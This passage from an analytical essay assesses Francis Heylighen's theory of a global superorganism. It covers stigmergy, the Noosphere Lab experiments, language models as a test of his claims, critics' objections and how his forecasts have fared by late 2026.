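Both methods extract a social judgement from things people do anyway, which strongly supports Heylighen's view that useful knowledge can emerge without a central editor. But the judgement is about what people link to or like, so a highly rated treatment for a cold may not work. The scores also influence what people see and link to next, so an early lead can grow, much as it did in the learning web.

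### From judgement to action

Heylighen calls ranking options a "rather trivial" part of deciding. The harder part is working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. He suggests that a search engine could begin to do this by matching a description of a problem to pages with reliable solutions.

Labelled links would help the web to reason. If the web recorded that a poodle is a kind of dog, a search about a sick poodle could include pages on dog diseases that never mention poodles. The decider could then carry out its choice. For example, a shopping program would find the best offer and order it. With a direct connection between brain and computer, a person might only need to think about going home for a taxi to arrive, with the fare paid automatically.

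These examples are about decisions for one person. Automating such decisions would not by itself give the superorganism a decider, which would have to make decisions for global society. A shopping program can speed up the market's control loop, but it doesn't decide what to do about a problem such as climate change, where people disagree about the goal and no one has the authority to impose a solution.

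### Coordination through traces

Heylighen's later work relies heavily on stigmergy, in which one action leaves a trace in a shared medium and the trace prompts the next action. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the idea to explain how termites build nests. *Stigmergy*, a blog post by Heylighen from February 2026, describes how a termite drops soil where soil has already accumulated. Columns and tunnels grow although no termite knows the plan. Ants similarly find food by following and reinforcing one another's scent trails.

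His main human example is Wikipedia. A reader corrects a mistake, and the new version prompts someone else to add a reference. They needn't meet, agree on a plan or be online at the same time, because the page shows what others have done and what is still missing.

The learning web is also an example of stigmergy. Each visitor's choice changes the strength of a link, and the new order of the links guides the next visitor. Stigmergy is broader, however, because the trace can be a whole text that people deliberately improve.

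A reader commenting under the post makes the good objection that ants and termites share a goal, while people often have conflicting ones. People can use a shared page to quarrel as easily as to collaborate. Stigmergy explains how people can build on one another's work without a manager, but they still need some agreement about what counts as an improvement.

### The Noosphere Lab

In 2026 Heylighen and his colleagues tried to compress this process into an hour. Heylighen's *Collective Thinking* describes the Noosphere Lab, a public event at his university where anonymous participants, some in the room and some online, edited a shared Google document at the same time. They had broad guidelines but no leader or assigned tasks, and anyone could change or delete anything.

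The participants wrote a story in one session and a discussion paper about stigmergy in another. Heylighen's post gives their number as around 30, while the abstract of the academic paper on the event (Heylighen, Busseniers and colleagues, 2026, in *Stigmergy*) gives it as about 40.

Participants started the story without a plot, characters or setting. Fragments appeared all over the document, and some participants found it hard to keep track of them. Others removed inconsistencies and connected the pieces into *The Museum of Unfinished*. The discussion paper seemed easier because people could choose separate sections on definitions, examples or limitations, but it still contained repetitions, gaps and inconsistent terms. In the abstract, Heylighen and colleagues call the results remarkably creative and conceptually diverse but limited in coherence.

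Heylighen concludes that stigmergy works best when a task divides into fairly independent parts. This is plausible because changing one character in a story can affect every later scene, while adding an example to a discussion paper may affect only one paragraph. But the participants had also prepared ideas for the discussion paper, which could explain some of the difference.

Heylighen defines collective intelligence as a group's capacity to produce better solutions, deeper insights or more complex designs than its members could separately. The Lab did not test this, since it had no control group and nobody compared the texts with what individuals could write in an hour. Heylighen and colleagues fairly call the sessions "demonstration experiments". The sessions showed that a few dozen strangers can produce a varied draft without a leader, but not that the group was more intelligent than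 its members.

The organisers suggest allowing more time and using "metamarks", notes in the text such as "reference needed" that direct people to unfinished work. Heylighen also opened copies of both documents for slower editing after the event.

### Whether a thinking network needs artificial intelligence

In the 2007 paper, Heylighen wrote that creative intelligence on the network "does not even require sophisticated artificial intelligence programs". He said that helping the flow of information organise itself was enough. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are the obvious test of this claim.

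A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The training program adjusts billions of connection strengths to reduce the model's errors. The model can then use the associations it has learned to answer questions, write and solve problems.

Heylighen correctly expected much of the intelligence to come from associations learned from the combined work of millions of people. He contrasted association with the logical deduction of traditional AI programs, and learned associations have proved far more powerful than hand-written rules. In 1996 he and Bollen also suggested extending the learning web by comparing the words in documents.

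Heylighen underestimated how much machinery it would take. The learning web adds a bonus whenever people use a link and has no measure of error, whereas a language model improves by correcting its errors. The model also learns in a separate training process on specialised computers rather than as a by-product of browsing. Developers then usually train it further on examples and ratings from people, although Heylighen had expected the network to think "without need for human supervision".

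The success of language models doesn't prove that a learning web could never think. But spreading activation selects from what is already in the network, while a language model can compose an answer that no page contains. A defender could reply that Heylighen defines the parts of a superorganism by their function, so a language model can serve as the associator whatever its design. A defender who argues this way can keep the prediction that the network would acquire an associator, but has to give up the claim that simple rules would be enough.

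Heylighen does not regard language models as conscious. On 10 March 2026, he published "Why LLMs are Not Sentient" on his blog, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, with a subtitle linking the question to existential risk. Two days later, he published "Can Chatbots suffer?", subtitled "More on (lack of) goal-directedness in AI". He is nevertheless optimistic about the technology, according to the description of his interview on the podcast *Hunger for Wholeness*, "Why AI Optimism and Our Values can Synergize with Francis Heylighen".

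The emphasis on goals fits his older theory, in which an organism acts to keep itself near a preferred state. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such state to maintain, so it resembles an associator without a decider. The distinction is less clear for a language model that works as an agent, since it can pursue a goal over many steps and correct its mistakes. To deny that such a system is goal-directed, Heylighen would need to argue that a goal supplied by a user or by training is not the system's own.

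On 9 April he published "The Next Transition: Beyond Thinking", subtitled "AI and the future of humanity". The title recalls the 1996 scheme, in which metarationality comes after thinking. By that standard, the network would have to form new concepts and change its own way of thinking to make the next transition. Retrieving and recombining what people have written would not be enough.

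## What critics dispute, and how the forecasts have fared

Some of the best objections to the global superorganism come from a paper Heylighen wrote with Campbell, *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995). They asked whether human groups can combine into a larger whole as cells combined into bodies. They took a position between Turchin, who regarded society as a superorganism, and Powers, who denied that anything above the individual could be a control system.

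### Competition among cooperators

Their argument starts with similar individuals that need the same resources. Trees in a forest compete for sunlight, so each must keep growing taller or be shaded by its neighbours. They end up with about as much light as before, but they have used resources to grow their trunks and the wind can topple them more easily.

If one individual's fitness (its chance of surviving and reproducing) rises by A while another's changes by ΔF, their combined fitness changes by A + ΔF and the first gains a lead of A − ΔF. With illustrative values of A = 2 and ΔF = −3, the pair loses 1 overall, but the first individual gains a lead of 5. If both gained 2, the pair would gain 4 and neither would gain a lead. Selection among individuals favors the one with the lead, so it can favor harmful competition over cooperation that would benefit everyone.

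Ants and cells escape this trap because their members can't easily compete. Worker ants are sterile and can spread their genes only by helping the queen. The cells of a body are genetically identical. Even so, few lineages evolved into complex organisms. Heylighen and Campbell cite the biologist Leo Buss, who counted 23 groups of single-celled organisms. Multicellular forms evolved in 17, but only plants, fungi and animals developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species.

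People still compete, genetically and otherwise, with those they cooperate with. Human groups hold together mostly through cultural conformity, but conformity also makes each group different from its neighbours. Solidarity inside a group usually comes with hostility towards outsiders. Heylighen and Campbell call this "clique selfishness" and find it at every level, from office colleagues to nations and religions.

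Competition among cities or nations can favour those whose members cooperate well. Heylighen and Campbell doubted Turchin's prediction of a world government because the world as a whole has no rivals. They saw a trend towards integration but expected the path to be "long and difficult".

### What Heylighen changed in 2007

In 2007, Heylighen still thought that humans were ambivalent about group life, but he had changed much of the surrounding argument. He now relied on network selection, which doesn't require rival worlds. He also treated the market as a control system, with demand as its reference level. In 1995, he and Campbell had said that markets fall short of control in Powers's sense because they usually correct only part of a disturbance and have no fixed reference level.

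The most important change concerns conformity. Heylighen now argued that people who choose between equally good options pick the one they meet most often. Fast global communication should therefore lead everyone to adopt the same standards, whereas slow communication had allowed different ones to develop. But Heylighen and Campbell had already given a good reason to doubt this. People find it easier to talk to those who share their beliefs, so groups can keep reinforcing their own views even when outsiders are easy to reach.

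Heylighen also gives an economic reason to expect that the world will not split into rival superorganisms. A country that isolates itself loses access to goods, knowledge and technology, as North Korea did. A large bloc would lose less, but progress accelerates, so a small difference between two blocs grows until the weaker one has to open up. He thinks the Cold War showed this.

### Ronfeldt and the return of rival blocs

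David Ronfeldt, an American political scientist, thinks events have moved in the opposite direction from Heylighen's forecast. In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?* (2025), he argues that global communication has not made people more alike, and that China's rise has intensified disagreement over which values are universal. He thinks separate, competing superorganisms are more likely now than they were in 2007. The magazine Noema (2025) similarly describes global interconnection as giving way to renewed nationalism.

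China is also a problem for Heylighen's economic argument, which Ronfeldt does not address. It grew rich by trading with its rivals, so a country can evidently keep its own political rules without cutting itself off. A defender could answer that this trade is itself integration. It does integrate what Heylighen calls the metabolism, but two powers can depend on each other's factories without accepting any common control.

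Ronfeldt finds superorganism theories in general too linear, because they jump from limited cooperation today to massive cooperation in the future. He also finds them too hierarchical, too dismissive of conflict and of other forms of organisation, too certain of a single destination, and too preoccupied with finding society's "organs".

The complaints about conflict and a single destination seem right. The complaint about hierarchy fits John Stewart, another theorist Ronfeldt discusses, much better than Heylighen, who expects hierarchies to flatten and relies heavily on markets. Heylighen would defend the search for organs as the source of specific predictions, so that complaint depends on how the predictions turned out. Ronfeldt's alternative is at least as speculative. He expects five to ten AI-based entities to emerge and look after the planet as a commons, based on an analogy with tectonic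 plates and the great ancient religions.

### What biologists say about a human transition

In a major evolutionary transition, individuals that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. In *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition from Individual to Group?* (2007), Stephen Stearns suggested that humans may have started such a transition without completing it. Heylighen and Campbell had reached a similar conclusion.

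In *Cultural Inheritance Is Driving a Transition in Human Evolution*, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood (2025) argue that the transition is still under way and that culture is overtaking genes as the main influence on how people survive. Eyeglasses and surgery, for example, solve problems much faster than natural selection could. Heylighen had made a related point, writing that it was hard to imagine a birth without hospitals, doctors and machinery.

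This supports Heylighen's view that people increasingly depend on society, but it doesn't show that society is becoming a single global organism. Waring and Wood describe individuals becoming part of cultural groups, and there are many such groups. A completed transition might leave several competing superorganisms, the outcome Ronfeldt expects.

Other writers do apply the word to the whole species. In *Superorganism*, Corning (2023) describes people as participants in an emerging global superorganism that depends on close cooperation. But he also writes of a "global survival crisis" and calls for a new social contract, which suggests that people do not yet cooperate as closely as a superorganism requires.

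### Whether integration brings freedom or control

Critics often fear that organic theories of society reduce people to cells that serve the whole. Heylighen replies that a superorganism works best when its members are free. He derives this from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which favours letting the parts make decisions and try different things. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants leave the established trails.

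His example of the opposite is the Soviet Union, where planners sent orders down but took little notice of their effects and could not work out how many shoes people needed. Heylighen also expects mutual dependence to restrain the powerful, since an organisation that relies on many others can't easily dominate them. He accepts that global integration requires common rules, but compares them to traffic rules. Drivers give up the choice of which side to drive on, and in return they can travel safely almost anywhere.

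Ronfeldt rejects the model but accepts that it points away from dictatorship. The reply rebuts the claim that every superorganism must be totalitarian, but it doesn't show that a free one will emerge. Repression may waste a society's abilities, but rulers can accept the waste if it keeps them in power. Heylighen himself blames totalitarian regimes on small groups protecting their privileges.

Technology also gives the controller more variety. Heylighen and Campbell wrote that "you cannot put a policeman next to every citizen", so the law has to rely on conscience and on neighbours watching one another. Software that scans messages and recognises faces can now do much of that policing.

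Heylighen and Campbell also describe an experiment that suggests flat networks may become centralised. Groups of five people, each holding a few playing cards, had to find the best poker hand they could make together. Groups that communicated through one central person did better than groups in which everyone could talk to everyone, even when the least able member was in the centre. With practice, the fully connected groups also stopped using many of their links and began to rely on a central person.

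Heylighen and Campbell infer that a coordinator is so useful that a group can benefit from having one even while it exploits its position. This is a serious problem for the claim that dependence limits rulers, because one side can depend more on the other. Controlling a hub that others need gives a lot of power, as Western governments showed in 2022 when they cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments.

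The philosopher Susan Schneider raised a different worry in 2024, that people could become nodes in a global brain driven by AI. This could happen without a dictator. Heylighen looked forward to something similar, since he wanted to minimise the barrier between a person's own thinking and the network's. His argument from variety offers little reassurance, because it implies that the system should give autonomy to whatever components supply the variety. If AI programs supply most of it, the argument for keeping people free is weaker.

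Heylighen also claimed that existing trends showed an "on-going increase in freedom, individualism, democracy and decentralization". The trend in democracy reversed at about the time he published this. In *Freedom in the World 2025*, the American organisation Freedom House reported the nineteenth consecutive year of global decline in political rights and civil liberties. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in its *Democracy Report 2025*, the first time in over two decades that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

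Heylighen could reply that he also meant the freedom to travel, choose a career and find information, which these reports largely leave out. The world is still far more democratic than it was a century ago. But he attributed the growth of freedom to increasing integration, and political freedom has declined for nearly twenty years while the internet has spread.

### The forecasts and their deadline

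Heylighen wrote that the failure of one of his model's predictions should prompt further thought, but that the failure of several would be "sufficient ground to abandon the model". He didn't say how many failures count as several. He expected most of the predicted developments within 10 to 20 years, or by 2027 counting from publication, but warned that timing is usually the weakest part of a forecast.

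Heylighen thought densely populated cities would benefit from delivery tunnels connecting every home to warehouses. Robots would load containers, conveyor belts would carry them to the customer's basement, and rubbish would leave the same way. He argued that building the tunnels would be no harder or costlier than building the roads, railways and sewers had been.

No city has such a network, and another year will not change that, so this forecast has failed. The Swiss company Cargo Sous Terrain has planned freight tunnels, but these would connect logistics hubs rather than homes. Robots now do much of the work in many warehouses, but a person usually still drives the parcel to the door. Heylighen compared costs without accounting for existing roads. A tunnel has to be cheaper than sending one more van down a street the city has already paid for.

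**A computer immune system.** Heylighen expected an artificial immune system to stem computer viruses by distinguishing a computer's own activity from an intruder's, as white blood cells distinguish the body from microbes. Security programs now do something similar by learning a system's normal activity and flagging departures from it. The British company Darktrace called its product the "Enterprise Immune System". Programs can also repair flaws. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

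The forecast was largely right, although the whole network has no single immune system. Companies and governments run their own defences, and techniques for finding flaws also help attackers.

**A web that learns associations.** Links on web pages still don't strengthen or fade as readers use them, but other systems do learn associations. Recommendation systems learn which things people choose together, and a Google executive testified in a 2023 American antitrust trial that the company's search engine learns from users' clicks. Language models learn associations from text. Heylighen was right that this kind of learning would develop but mostly wrong about where. He imagined it happening openly on the shared web, but most of these associations belong to companies.

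**Software that buys things.** Heylighen expected a shopping agent to find the best offer and order it. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks such as ordering groceries. It was first available to US subscribers paying $200 a month and asked them to approve an order before placing it. The forecast clearly succeeded if its deadline is 2027, but Operator came too late for the 2020 deadline implied by the draft.

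The last forecast was a global consensus on values and standards. Heylighen argued that all cultures value health, honesty, freedom and safety, and disagree mainly about how to put these values into practice. He expected the network to speed up discussion of these disagreements.

*Worldwide Divergence of Values*, by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024), compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved further apart, especially those concerning tolerance and self-expression. The gap widened most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. That pattern fits the 1995 account of conformity within groups better than the 2007 account of conformity across the world.

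Heylighen's forecast was right about some technical standards, such as the internet protocols that computers everywhere use, but wrong about values. People have a strong reason to match each other's technical standards, because someone who buys an incompatible device can't use it with other people's. There is no similar penalty for disagreeing with a distant country about divorce.

### Would a simpler theory have done as well?

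Heylighen bases his case for the organism model on these specific predictions, which he thinks a simpler theory could not easily have made. But he could already point to people working on most of these ideas.

| Forecast | What he could already point to | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery tunnels to homes | Dutch prototypes | Failure |
| Computer immune system | A 1998 design by computer scientists | Success, in many separate systems |
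| Web that learns associations | His own experiments and early recommendation systems | Success, by other means |
| Software that buys for its user | Programs that compared prices | Success |
| Consensus on values and standards | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Partial success on standards, failure on values |

Someone who believed only that engineers would keep improving useful inventions could have predicted all three clear successes. Computer viruses were a growing nuisance, the web was hard to search and shopping took time. The comparison with biology inspired some of the engineering, including the immune system for computers and the learning web, but a programmer can borrow an idea from white blood cells or neurons without believing that society is alive.

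The tunnel forecast failed most clearly, and it is more informative because it also owed the most to the organism model. A general theory of technical progress implies that deliveries will become cheaper, but not that cities will build tunnels to every basement. Heylighen favoured the tunnels partly on practical grounds, but he also called them "a real equivalent of the body's circulatory system".

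Whether Heylighen should now abandon the model depends on how many failed predictions count as "several". The predictions about tunnels and the convergence of values have failed. The predicted growth of democracy would be a third failure, though Heylighen did not list it among the model's specific predictions. A defender could fairly count only the first two and keep the model, but would find it harder to claim the successful predictions as evidence for it.

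### How Heylighen sees the trends now

In 2007, Heylighen expected rapid change to "temporarily" increase stress, conflict and confusion. He thought that probably only a major catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could stop the superorganism from developing.

The confusion has lasted. In *The Third Story of the Universe*, Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2025) describe a world that is "ever more volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous" and argue that this has eroded people's sense of coherence. As a remedy, they offer an evolutionary worldview to complement and replace the older religious and mechanistic ones. On 18 March 2026, Heylighen published "Cultivating the Noosphere" on his blog, about people's role in the age of AI. On 15 April, he published "Is the world on the verge of collapse?", subtitled "Let's look at the data".
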